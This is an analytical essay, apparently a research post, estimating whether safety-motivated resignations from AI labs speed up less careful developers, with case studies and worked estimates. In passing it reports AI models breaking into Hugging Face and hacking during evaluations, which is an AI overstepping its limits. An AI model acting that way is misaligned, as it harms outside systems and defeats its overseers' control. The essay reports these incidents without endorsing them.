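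This is the clearest dated example of a race response to Anthropic. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, the rumours brought the boom forward by about three and a half months. Nobody can know whether it would have waited, though, and it might have launched early anyway to get ahead of Google or to collect feedback. The episode also suggests that a careful company can provoke rivals even when it holds a model back, because they may respond to rumours about it.

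For some time after that, Anthropic released little that the leading developers needed to match. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was only slightly better on most tests than GPT-4, which was then a year old. Commercial pressure from Anthropic came later. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, mostly from businesses that built its models into their own products. OpenAI and Google were competing for the same customers.

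A commenter in the forum thread *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* thinks that Anthropic shortens AI timelines at least a little, but not by much. The commenter argues that even a company unconcerned about catastrophe has reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security holes, but becomes more willing to release despite them when it faces another serious competitor. This is plausible, but the competition mainly affects when companies release models and how well they test them first. A rushed release speeds up development only indirectly, for example by bringing in money sooner or giving competitors something to copy.

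### Zarkesh's charges

Zarkesh published his letter on 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December. He believes Anthropic has significantly sped up the race in three ways: it pushed the frontier forward, it helped Chinese companies through distillation, and it pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. He had led a team that built research infrastructure. But he joined only in October 2024, when Anthropic already had about 1,000 employees, so he did not witness the founding or the early strategy changes he describes.

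There is solid evidence that Chinese companies tried to copy Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. DeepSeek is near the bottom of the safety index, which doesn't grade the other two. But the copying counts as an effect of Anthropic's existence only if it gave these companies something they couldn't have got from OpenAI's or Google's models. They presumably used Claude because it was better for some purposes, so they probably gained something this way, though certainly less than everything they learned from Claude.

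The charge about self-improvement is harder to test. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. Anthropic itself has become faster. Its report *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

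METR's researchers think much of that improvement came from AI's help with the work. OpenAI has capable coding models too, so it would probably have started automating its research at about the same time even if Anthropic hadn't existed. If OpenAI or Google had decided to move people or computing power into this work because Anthropic had done so, that would be evidence of a race response, but no such decision is public.

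In posts reproduced in The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first". This suggests that the company was caught in a race, but the posts don't settle who started it.

Zarkesh worries even more about cooperation. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so he thinks it has an incentive to keep believing the worst of them. He fears that this has hampered agreements between companies and between countries to slow down. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported another line from the letter, that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hoped to influence.

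His account of the incentive is convincing, and he admits that he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. But whether that incentive prevented an agreement to slow down depends on what OpenAI, Google and two governments would have done if Anthropic had been friendlier. If they would have agreed, losing that agreement would matter far more than a few days gained, but there is no way to observe what they would have done.

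Another charge is that Anthropic makes building AI respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who says that if people so worried about AI are building it, that makes it acceptable for anyone to do so. This may influence young researchers choosing a job, but it is less likely to have influenced Meta or xAI, whose owners had shown no sign of needing others' approval to build AI.

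### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic has given three main reasons for building frontier models. In a 2023 statement, it argued that safety researchers need such models to make progress, because some dangers appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. Amodei also says that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first and because it offers great benefits, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Finally, he says a careful competitor can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top".

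Safety researchers need access to capable models, but their employer doesn't have to be in the lead. They could study a model that was six months behind the best, or one that belonged to another company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The list includes a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". But according to Zvi's later post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei accepts that a company can race to the top from second place. If he is right, the need to influence others doesn't justify taking the lead either.

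The claim that others would have advanced anyway is partly right. OpenAI built ChatGPT after Anthropic's founders had left, and Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 without releasing it widely, so the boom would probably have come without Anthropic. Critics answer that GPT-3 came years earlier than it would have without Amodei's group, and that Google's executives reacted slowly even after seeing it. That is a reasonable argument about the founders' careers, but it has little bearing on their resignation. After 2021, several well-funded companies could train large language models, so one more made less difference.

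#### Raising standards

Amodei's theory is that standards spread between AI companies through hiring. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and Zvi points out that candidates may name a practice simply to fit in at Anthropic.

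One recent event fits the theory. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI promised to match this, and Zvi reported in December that it was allowing embedded evaluators in at least some form. But OpenAI already had a strong reason of its own to accept more scrutiny, because its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Coxon thought the attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down.

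Standards have also moved the other way. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in some circumstances, Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Rivals' progress thus led the most careful company to weaken a precaution, which is roughly the opposite of what its founders hoped their example would do. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained anything sooner, but the promise could have slowed it later.

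#### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

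The delay lets us test whether rivals ease off when a competitor slows down, which would make R negative, but it is too early to tell. The models that OpenAI and Google released in November, which Zvi covered in *AI #196*, aren't evidence either way, because both companies must have trained them well before the announcement. The start dates of their next pretraining runs would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish those.

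Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, since the company had been on the stock market for only eleven days, but investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster. That weakens the view that a company in this position can't risk slowing down at all, though investors might have reacted worse to a longer delay.

### A company that sells nothing

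Ilya Sutskever doesn't count as having resigned over safety, but he designed his new company, Safe Superintelligence, to avoid the pressures that critics see at Anthropic. He founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its only product would be a safe AI system far more capable than people, and that it would sell nothing before then, to shield the research from commercial pressure.

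By spring 2025, the company had raised about $3 billion and investors valued it at $32 billion. At the end of that year it still hadn't released a model. The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't grade it.

This plan removes most of the reasons rivals would respond, because Safe Superintelligence takes no customers from them and gives them no model to match or copy. But it still competes with them for researchers, chips and investors' money. In mid-2025, Meta, a less careful developer, reportedly tried to buy the company, and after Sutskever refused, Meta recruited Gross, a co-founder who was then chief executive. Gross's move, like Tulloch's from Thinking Machines Lab, could have given Meta knowledge that his start-up had never published or built into a product.

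The plan may not last, either. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company might release something earlier, both because the work could take a long time and because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Anthropic also kept its first model for research, then began selling access to it within about a year. A company that needs billions of dollars for computing power will struggle to go long without revenue, so its founders' promise not to compete is weak evidence of what it will do in five years.

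### When a new company speeds up the others

A new careful company is most likely to speed up less careful ones when it trains models good enough to take their customers. Competition is probably the main way Anthropic has sped up other developers, and this effect continues as long as the company competes. Anthropic's stock market debut raised $81 billion, and The Week quotes a prediction that it will spend the money on computing power to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. Buying chips may briefly slow rivals by leaving fewer for them, but it also encourages suppliers to build more.

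Once a company sells access to its models, other developers can try to copy them, which helps those that are behind more than those in the lead. The attempts to copy Claude came from developers that were behind. Rivals hiring Anthropic's people seems to have mattered least, because the founders joined no rival and, according to Zarkesh, few people leave the company. A company like Safe Superintelligence has no customers and no public model, so it could help a less careful developer mainly by losing staff to it.

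OpenAI lost the staff who founded Anthropic in 2020–2021, but the competition between the two companies continues. The founding of Anthropic has therefore probably sped up less careful developers overall, whichever company is used as the standard for carefulness. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of the effect in days per year. Someone who thinks Anthropic's example has made other companies safer could accept this and still think the founders were right to leave.

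One person who leaves today to join a start-up is responsible for only part of such an effect. Their share depends on how much weaker the new company would have been without them. If a start-up speeds up less careful rivals by 20 days a year, and one recruit accounts for a twentieth of that, the recruit's share of R is one day. A founder without whom nobody would have invested could account for all 20 days. For a start-up that never trains a frontier model, R should be close to zero.

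## What happens at the company they leave

A resignation may slow the old employer, because it has lost someone who did useful work, and may also make it less careful, because it has lost someone who worried about the dangers. The formula covers only the change in speed (O for a less careful employer, C for a more careful one). An estimate should list the change in care separately, since a few days' delay would not make up for the company dropping a test that would have caught something serious.

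### What close colleagues lose

The harm a departure causes is hard to measure from ordinary cases, because people often leave when a project is already going badly. Economists have therefore studied sudden deaths, which have little to do with how the work was going.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) identified 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still doing research, and traced 5,267 of their coauthors at medical schools. They matched almost all of these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent coauthor had not died, and compared how much the two groups published, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. The coauthors of those who died published about 8 percent less afterwards, or 5 percent less excluding papers written with the dead scientist. The gap took three or four years to become clear, and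 it didn't close.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied more typical inventors. In American patent and tax records they found 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and paired each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for as many patents. Eight years after the deaths, the co-inventors of those who died were earning 4 percent less than the co-inventors of those who lived. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower.

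Most of this loss was in patents the co-inventors would have shared with the person who died. Averaged over the years after the death, the co-inventors' patents fell by about 9 percent, but by only about 3 percent when Jaravel and colleagues left out patents shared with the deceased. The loss was larger for pairs who had worked together longer or more recently. There was no clear loss when the person who died had been in a lower earnings bracket than the survivor.

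The death did not harm inventors at the same company who had never shared a patent with the deceased. They patented slightly more afterward, perhaps because the death freed up promotions and resources. Jaravel and colleagues looked for harm to these coworkers mainly in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, where the effect of one death should be easiest to notice.

The two studies disagree about what colleagues lose. Azoulay and colleagues found that how often people had written together made little difference, but the output of those who worked on the most similar topics fell by over a tenth more than that of the others. They conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. Jaravel and colleagues think that two people get better at working together with practice, and that a survivor has to build up that experience again with someone else. Losing the person who sets the direction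 of pretraining would hurt everyone who relied on their judgement if ideas matter most, but only long-standing teammates if practice does, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for just four months.

A star's absence can also help other people. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) summarises a later paper by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, which found that scientists who had never worked with the star published 8 percent more in the star's field after the star's death. Many were new to the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a junior researcher who gets computing time for an idea that the leaver had blocked.

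### From a death to a resignation

These studies follow individual colleagues, whereas O measures the company's loss. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring that loss because it separates collaborators by employer. Across 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in Germany, it found a moderate loss of output among collaborators in general, but none among those who worked for the same employer as the deceased. Collaborators at the same employer were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

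Poege and colleagues attribute this to bargaining power. The employer needs the remaining collaborators to fill the gap, so the collaborators can ask for more resources and better conditions. The timing fits, because the changes in their careers came before any effect on their patents. But the company may have taken those resources from another team, so it could still have lost overall.

*Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how losing an employee affects a company. When someone who had joined an American start-up in its first year died, the start-up had lower revenue and fewer employees for at least ten years. The death of a later joiner caused only a small and temporary decline. Someone who resigns from a large frontier developer today will usually be more like the later joiner.

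Unlike someone who dies, someone who resigns can hand over their work and answer questions for a few weeks, which reduces the loss. But a resignation can also persuade colleagues to leave.

In an invented example, a developer with 500 researchers loses one who worked closely with five others. If each of the five becomes 8 percent less productive, the company loses the equivalent of 0.4 researchers. If the post also stays empty for six months, the company loses another 0.5 over the year. The total of 0.9 is 0.18 percent of its research staff, or about two-thirds of a day of progress a year. If the leaver did the work of ten average colleagues, the loss would be about four days.

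The losses of 3 or 4 days a year in the earlier examples therefore look too high for an ordinary researcher at a large developer, though plausible for an exceptional one. Even these results assume that progress rises in proportion to staff. Azoulay and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to fields that depend more on equipment, and AI research depends heavily on chips. If computing power is the main limit on a company's progress, losing one person slows it less.

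### Filling the vacancy

How long the loss lasts depends on how easily the company can replace the person who left. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. After a death, the remaining workers were more likely to stay and earned more on average, with the raises going mainly to those in the same occupation as the deceased. Firms would have no reason to pay them more if they could easily hire somebody equally good, so the results imply that replacing an experienced worker is expensive.

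In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger and Heining (2022) found that the costs were higher for specialised skills and in labour markets with few suitable candidates. Both conditions apply to frontier research. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the best researchers as in extraordinarily short supply. Replacing one of them may take longer than the estimated six months, while filling a junior post with hundreds of applicants may take less time.

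The effect on competitors also depends on where the replacement comes from. If Anthropic fills a vacancy by hiring from OpenAI, OpenAI then has a vacancy of its own, as it did when Leike moved. If Anthropic hires a new graduate instead, no competitor loses anyone.

#### Replacement by AI

AI systems might do some of the work of researchers who leave. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that share keeps growing, losing a researcher may eventually make little difference to a company.

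The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company used its own models to rate who had led the work. People also supervised the work Claude led. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean Claude could take over 26 percent of a departing employee's job. Claude was already doing its share before anyone resigned, so the vacancy consists of work the company still gave to a person. To fill it with AI, the company would need models that can do that work and would have to divert computing power from other uses.

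Automation could even make some departures more damaging to the company. A researcher who directs dozens of AI agents gets more done than one who works alone, and if that researcher leaves and nobody else knows which experiments the agents should run next, all of their work may be delayed. For now it seems sensible to lower O for people who mostly carry out well-specified engineering tasks, and to leave it unchanged for people who decide what to try.

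### Losing the people who worry

In an online discussion of Leo Gao's pledge to avoid some kinds of work at OpenAI, one commenter argued that if social pressure drives out only some of the researchers who fear AI, while those who don't fear it stay, this might slow AI by 1 percent and cut the field's awareness of risk by 10 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either of them.

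Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 seriously worry about catastrophe. If ten of the 100 leave, the company loses 1 percent of its researchers but 10 percent of the worried ones. If 500 were worried, the same ten departures would remove only 2 percent of them. The argument that resignations make a company less careful is therefore strongest where few people are worried. The petition that more than 1,000 employees signed in July 2026 suggests that worry is now fairly common at the leading companies, though signing a petition takes less conviction than giving up a job.

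The argument also assumes that how careful a company is depends on how many worried people it employs, and that a resignation doesn't change what their colleagues think. Either could be wrong. One head of safety who can delay a release may matter more than fifty worried engineers who can't, and a respected colleague's resignation may alarm people who had not thought much about the risk. Someone who leaves may also still be able to influence how developers handle danger, as Josh Engels can after leaving Google DeepMind to test models at METR.

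Another commenter replied that the comparison should be between a worried researcher trying to change the company from inside and the same researcher putting that effort into campaigning against what it does after leaving. Which works better depends on how much the company can still be changed. The commenter thought Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying.

Kokotajlo's record gives this some support. After journalists reported on the agreement he had refused to sign, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. He probably could not have achieved that by raising the matter quietly with his manager. He was less successful with SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. He and William Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor saying that OpenAI's objections did not seem to be in good faith, but the governor vetoed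 the bill. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that he had probably made a positive difference at the company but should have left sooner.

### Ten people in a careless company

In an essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered the harder case of a company that is rushing and mostly ignores the danger, but has about ten people inside who take it seriously. He thought they could still do useful work that needed few resources and got in nobody's way, perhaps with 3 percent of the company's computing power.

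Some people who replied thought this was far too hopeful. They said that almost every useful precaution makes somebody's work harder, and that a company in a hurry will not risk breaking a system that works. One put the group's likely share of computing power closer to 0.3 percent, because managers would value its work less than other teams'. But the same critic accepted that even this would be enough for some useful safety research, and that the group might be able to monitor how the company used its own models, as long as the checks ran afterwards and delayed nobody. Several people agreed that ten politically skilled insiders could achieve much more than ten safety researchers picked at random.

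One participant in the discussion had spoken to many people who left leading companies because they thought the companies weren't cautious enough. He said he usually advised safety staff against leaving a company that had very few of them. He made an exception for Anthropic, where he thought enough people would try to put reasonable precautions in place that one more or less made little difference.

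This advice implies that a resignation reduces care most at the companies that rank lowest on safety, if they employ anyone who worries about it. That may be too simple, because a lone worried employee is easy to ignore. Ten can support each other in a meeting, and losing two or three might leave the rest too weak to win an argument. One resignation could therefore do more harm in a group of ten than in a group of two.

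Others objected that the advice misunderstood why people leave. They said that very few safety staff had quit purely in protest, and that those few had not thought staying was workable. An employee whose managers have stopped listening takes little influence away by leaving, so a good question is what a particular leaver had recently managed to change. If they had changed nothing, their departure probably doesn't make the company less careful, unless a new manager or an accident would have made people listen to them.

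According to The Next Web, Coxon thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate given the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. If he is right, the advice to stay has another problem, because keeping a few more worried researchers would do little unless they could reduce that pressure.

### OpenAI in 2024

The clearest case of a company losing many of its worried staff is OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August, only about 16 were left. Those who left included Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and several less prominent researchers. Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the departures and people had individually given up.

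He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left. This looks like the loss of care that the argument predicts, but Kokotajlo said his concerns about the company's culture had begun before November 2023, when Altman was fired and rehired and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. By his account, people left because OpenAI was becoming less careful. Their departures may then have made it even less careful, but his count can't separate the two effects.

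The count is also limited because it comes from one critic who had already left and excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. Some of the remaining superalignment staff moved to other teams, where they could do similar work. OpenAI said it was proud of its record on safety. It set up a safety committee in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. A committee doesn't replace the 14 researchers who left, but the company still had people responsible for safety.

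The effect on OpenAI's speed is also hard to see. The company released its preview of o1 the month after Goldman's article, so losing nearly half of its AGI safety staff evidently didn't prevent a major advance, though the advance might have come sooner if they had stayed.

### After Coxon's resignation

The reaction inside companies in September 2026 was very different. A New York Times report, republished by The Irish Times, describes messages Anthropic employees sent each other after Coxon's post. One wrote that Coxon had only said publicly what they had all been saying, and another thought it was good that he had taken the group chat public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google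 DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would kill us all.

Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta used encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do. Two days after Coxon's post, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Two days after Mishkin's announcement, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, which Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported.

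Much of this had begun before Coxon resigned. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' hacking that summer, both said they were pausing some evaluations. Employees at three companies had already met to discuss what to do, and many had agreed that AI was moving too fast. The petition also came before his post. If Coxon had caused all of this, his resignation would have made the companies more careful, and awareness would have risen rather than fallen by the estimated 10 percent.

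Coxon said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had increased his fears. The same incidents therefore help explain both why he left and why his colleagues spoke out, and some of those colleagues would probably have spoken out even if he had stayed. Amodei published his 3,800-word essay only four days after the resignation, so he may have started writing it before Coxon resigned.

Coxon probably influenced when colleagues spoke out and gave them the courage to do so. Employees find it easier to express a fear in public when a colleague has just done so and millions of people are discussing it. Leike's accusation in May 2024 was just as blunt, but more people left afterwards, and there was no comparable movement among those who stayed. The difference suggests that a resignation has much more effect when colleagues are already alarmed. Someone who leaves in a quiet month, or whose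 post few people read, can't be expected to have the same effect.

Executives' statements are also weak evidence of what their companies will do. Altman's offer depended on rivals slowing down too, and the companies feared that an agreement between them could break competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did later delay its next pretraining run, but nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation was a reason.

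Researchers who stayed have also influenced their employers. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. But OpenAI says its policies mainly reflect what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash. Staying has risks too, as OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

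An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep their best researchers. That pressure works only if executives believe researchers might leave, and a resignation like Coxon's makes the threat more credible. But someone who has left can't threaten to leave again, so the people who stay need to be numerous enough, or hard enough to replace, for the company to care about losing them.

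## Worked estimates for three kinds of resignation

Nobody has measured the quantities in the formula at an AI company, so every input below is illustrative. The estimates show roughly how big the effects could be and which inputs matter most.

| Input | Illustrative value | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from hiring the leaver instead of the next-best candidate (u) | 3 days a year | A good researcher joins a company that has other good candidates |
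| Old employer's loss | 0.18 days a year (0.05%) | One of 1,000 researchers is 0.1% of the staff, halved because progress also depends on computing power |
| Chance of joining a less careful developer other than the old employer (p) | 5% | Half the 10% suggested by past departures, because both individual leavers below have other plans |
| Share of any change in a careful developer's pace that passes to the less careful ones, taken together | 10% | A guess |

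In these estimates, the same person is worth 3 days to the new employer and 0.18 days to the old one. The old employer keeps colleagues who know most of what the leaver knew, whereas the new one may gain knowledge that nobody there has. Even so, a ratio of about seventeen is generous for most researchers, especially alignment researchers who have never worked on post-training.

The results cover the first year after the resignation. The new employer would usually gain less in later years, as the leaver's knowledge goes out of date.

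### Case 1: an alignment researcher joins a more careful company

Suppose an alignment researcher leaves a less careful developer for a more careful one, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The estimate uses a 5 percent chance that she soon moves to another less careful developer.

S = 0.05 × 3 = 0.15

O = 0.18

R = 0.10 × 3 = 0.30

T = 0.15 − 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.27

C = 3

G = 0.27 − 3 = −2.73

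The less careful developers speed up by 0.27 days a year, or about six and a half hours, but they lose 2.73 days relative to the careful company. The move therefore suits someone who wants the careful company to lead, but not someone who wants every developer to slow down.

The race response accounts for the whole increase in T. Without it, T would be −0.03, so the claim that this researcher speeds up less careful developers depends on the input with the least evidence. The calculation also counts a full year of her work for the careful company even if she moves on. Correcting for that changes G to about −2.6 and barely affects T.

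### Case 2: a pretraining researcher leaves the most careful company

Suppose a pretraining researcher quits the most careful company and probably leaves the field. Jacob Coxon is the closest real example. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on AI safety research, and has promised to donate the value of his OpenAI shares to safety organisations. Five percent may be too high an estimate of the chance that he joins a less careful developer, though he could change his mind.

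The old employer is a careful one, so its loss goes into C and O is zero.

S = 0.05 × 3 = 0.15

R = 0.10 × (−0.18) = −0.018

T = 0.15 − 0.018 = 0.13

C = −0.18

G = 0.13 + 0.18 = 0.31

The careful company's own loss makes up 58 percent of G and would happen even if the researcher never worked again. Ruling out a job at a less careful developer would therefore lower G only to 0.16. But this depends on p being low. If p were 10 percent, the company's loss would make up only 39 percent of G. A pretraining researcher who had just helped plan a large training run could also be worth more than 3 days to a rival, which would reduce that share further.

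A company's own decisions can matter far more than one resignation. If Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run sets its progress back by 42 days, the same 10 percent race response would slow the less careful developers by 4.2 days. They would then gain 37.8 days on Anthropic, which is about 120 times the G of this resignation.

A resignation's influence on company policy could easily outweigh its direct effects. If Coxon's departure had raised the chance of Anthropic's delay by one percentage point, which nobody has shown, it would have added 0.38 days to G and taken 0.04 off T. The formula also leaves out political action, which Coxon told AFP was the only thing that would slow the companies down.

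### Where the signs change

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, for T or G to change sign. "Never" means that no possible value would change the sign, provided the leaver is at least as useful as the next candidate.

| Input (starting value) | Alignment researcher: T | Alignment researcher: G | Pretraining researcher: T | Pretraining researcher: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
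| Speed-up from the hire (3 days) | 1.2 days | Never | 0.36 days | Never |
| Old employer's loss (0.18 days) | 0.45 days | Never | 1.5 days | Never |
| Chance of joining a less careful developer (5%) | Never | 96% | 0.6% | Never |
| Race response (10%) | 1% | 101% | 83% | 183% |

The sign of G is secure in both cases if the companies are ranked correctly. For the alignment researcher, it would reverse only if rivals sped up by more than the careful company did, or if she were almost certain to move to a less careful company.

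The sign of T is much less certain. For the alignment researcher, T is negative if the hire is worth less than 1.2 days, which is quite possible for someone who studies finished models. For the pretraining researcher, T is negative if the chance of joining a less careful developer is below 0.6 percent. The chance might be that low for someone as committed to leaving the industry as Coxon.

Changing one input at a time can also mislead, because an exceptional researcher is probably valuable to both employers. If the old employer loses 3 days instead of 0.18, T becomes −2.55 and G becomes −5.55 for the alignment researcher. For the pretraining researcher, T becomes −0.15 and G becomes 2.85. An exceptional researcher's departure is therefore more likely than an ordinary researcher's to slow the less careful developers, unless the exceptional researcher joins one of them.

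### Case 3: a whole staff moves together

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023).

The letter was about bringing Altman back, not about safety, and many of the staff had money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that they had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, a deal that was unlikely to go through without him. On Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, so the staff never moved. The case is still a good test of the formula because few frontier developers have come so close to losing everyone to a single employer.

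#### Why adding up individuals fails

The inputs above give results that are not believable if 747 employees move from OpenAI to Microsoft. At 3 days per recruit, Microsoft would speed up by 2,241 days a year, or more than six extra years of progress every year. At 0.18 days per departure, OpenAI would lose only 134 days a year, so its remaining 23 employees would keep it going at almost two-thirds of its old pace.

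The estimated gain is too high because the recruits know many of the same things. The estimated loss is too low because the 0.18 figure assumes that colleagues cover for the person who left, and here the colleagues leave too.

Adding up each person's contribution also misses what people can do only as a team. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a study of star financial analysts, found that their performance dropped as soon as they changed employers and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest among those who moved alone or to a weaker firm, while those who brought teammates showed no significant decline. Training models is very different from financial analysis, and analysts who could bring a team may have been unusual in other ways. But Danish workers in a wide range of jobs earn about 5.5 percent more when they change employers together than when they move separately, so many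 employers seem to expect a similar benefit.

A real move of this kind took place in March 2024, when Microsoft hired almost the whole team of Inflection, a small chatbot company, and paid for a licence to its intellectual property. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the deal. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) concluded that hiring a team with the right know-how can count as a merger even if the buyer gets nothing else. Because they moved together and had the licence, the former Inflection staff could carry on with their old plans inside Microsoft. The CMA allowed the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

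#### A range for the whole team

For a team that moves intact, it makes more sense to estimate how much progress the team loses by moving. Suppose OpenAI's staff would have lost between 30 and 180 days in their first year at Microsoft, and that OpenAI would have made no progress without them.

The 30-day figure assumes that the team could have kept using OpenAI's models and Microsoft's chips. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and GeekWire reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had wanted to make sure Microsoft had access to the partnership's intellectual property. By the evening after Altman's firing, Microsoft had also prepared a new subsidiary to employ him, according to court documents described by GeekWire.

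The 180-day figure allows for rebuilding code and retraining models, and it may be too low. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (August 2025) announced the first general model the group had trained from start to finish, about 17 months after the Inflection staff arrived. But Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in the meantime, so it may not have been in a hurry.

The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't grade Microsoft, so the result depends on where one ranks it.

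| Assumed ranking | T in the first year (days) | G in the first year (days) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft both less careful | −180 to −30 | −180 to −30 |
| OpenAI careful, Microsoft less careful | About 150 to 300 | About 510 to 660 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft both careful | −18 to −3 | 27 to 162 |

If both companies count as less careful, a less careful team has changed owners and lost time in the move. If only Microsoft does, a leading developer has moved from the careful group to the less careful one. The estimate therefore depends far more on how the companies are ranked than on how long the disruption lasts.

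The first result could also reverse. If OpenAI hired new staff and regained a quarter of its old pace in the second year, while the team at Microsoft was back at full speed, T would be about 91. There would then be two developers instead of one, much as there were after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

The team might not have stayed together either. An OpenAI investor told The Irish Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the company's staff, and Nadella feared losing them to competitors. In Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he says he wanted to keep Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman from joining Google or xAI, or starting a new company.

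Suppose 75 of the 747 had joined five other less careful developers, split evenly among them. If each recruit sped up their new employer by 3 days, the combined speedup would be 225 days. If each further recruit to the same company added half as much as the one before, it would be about 30 days. Even the lower figure would cancel out a 30-day disruption at Microsoft.

#### A threat that nobody carried out

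These ranges assume that the staff would have left. Wccftech, summarising Business Insider's reporting, says that several current and former employees described the plan to join Microsoft as a bluff, and that some felt pressured to sign. If the chance of a move was 10 percent, the expected effects are a tenth of those in the table.

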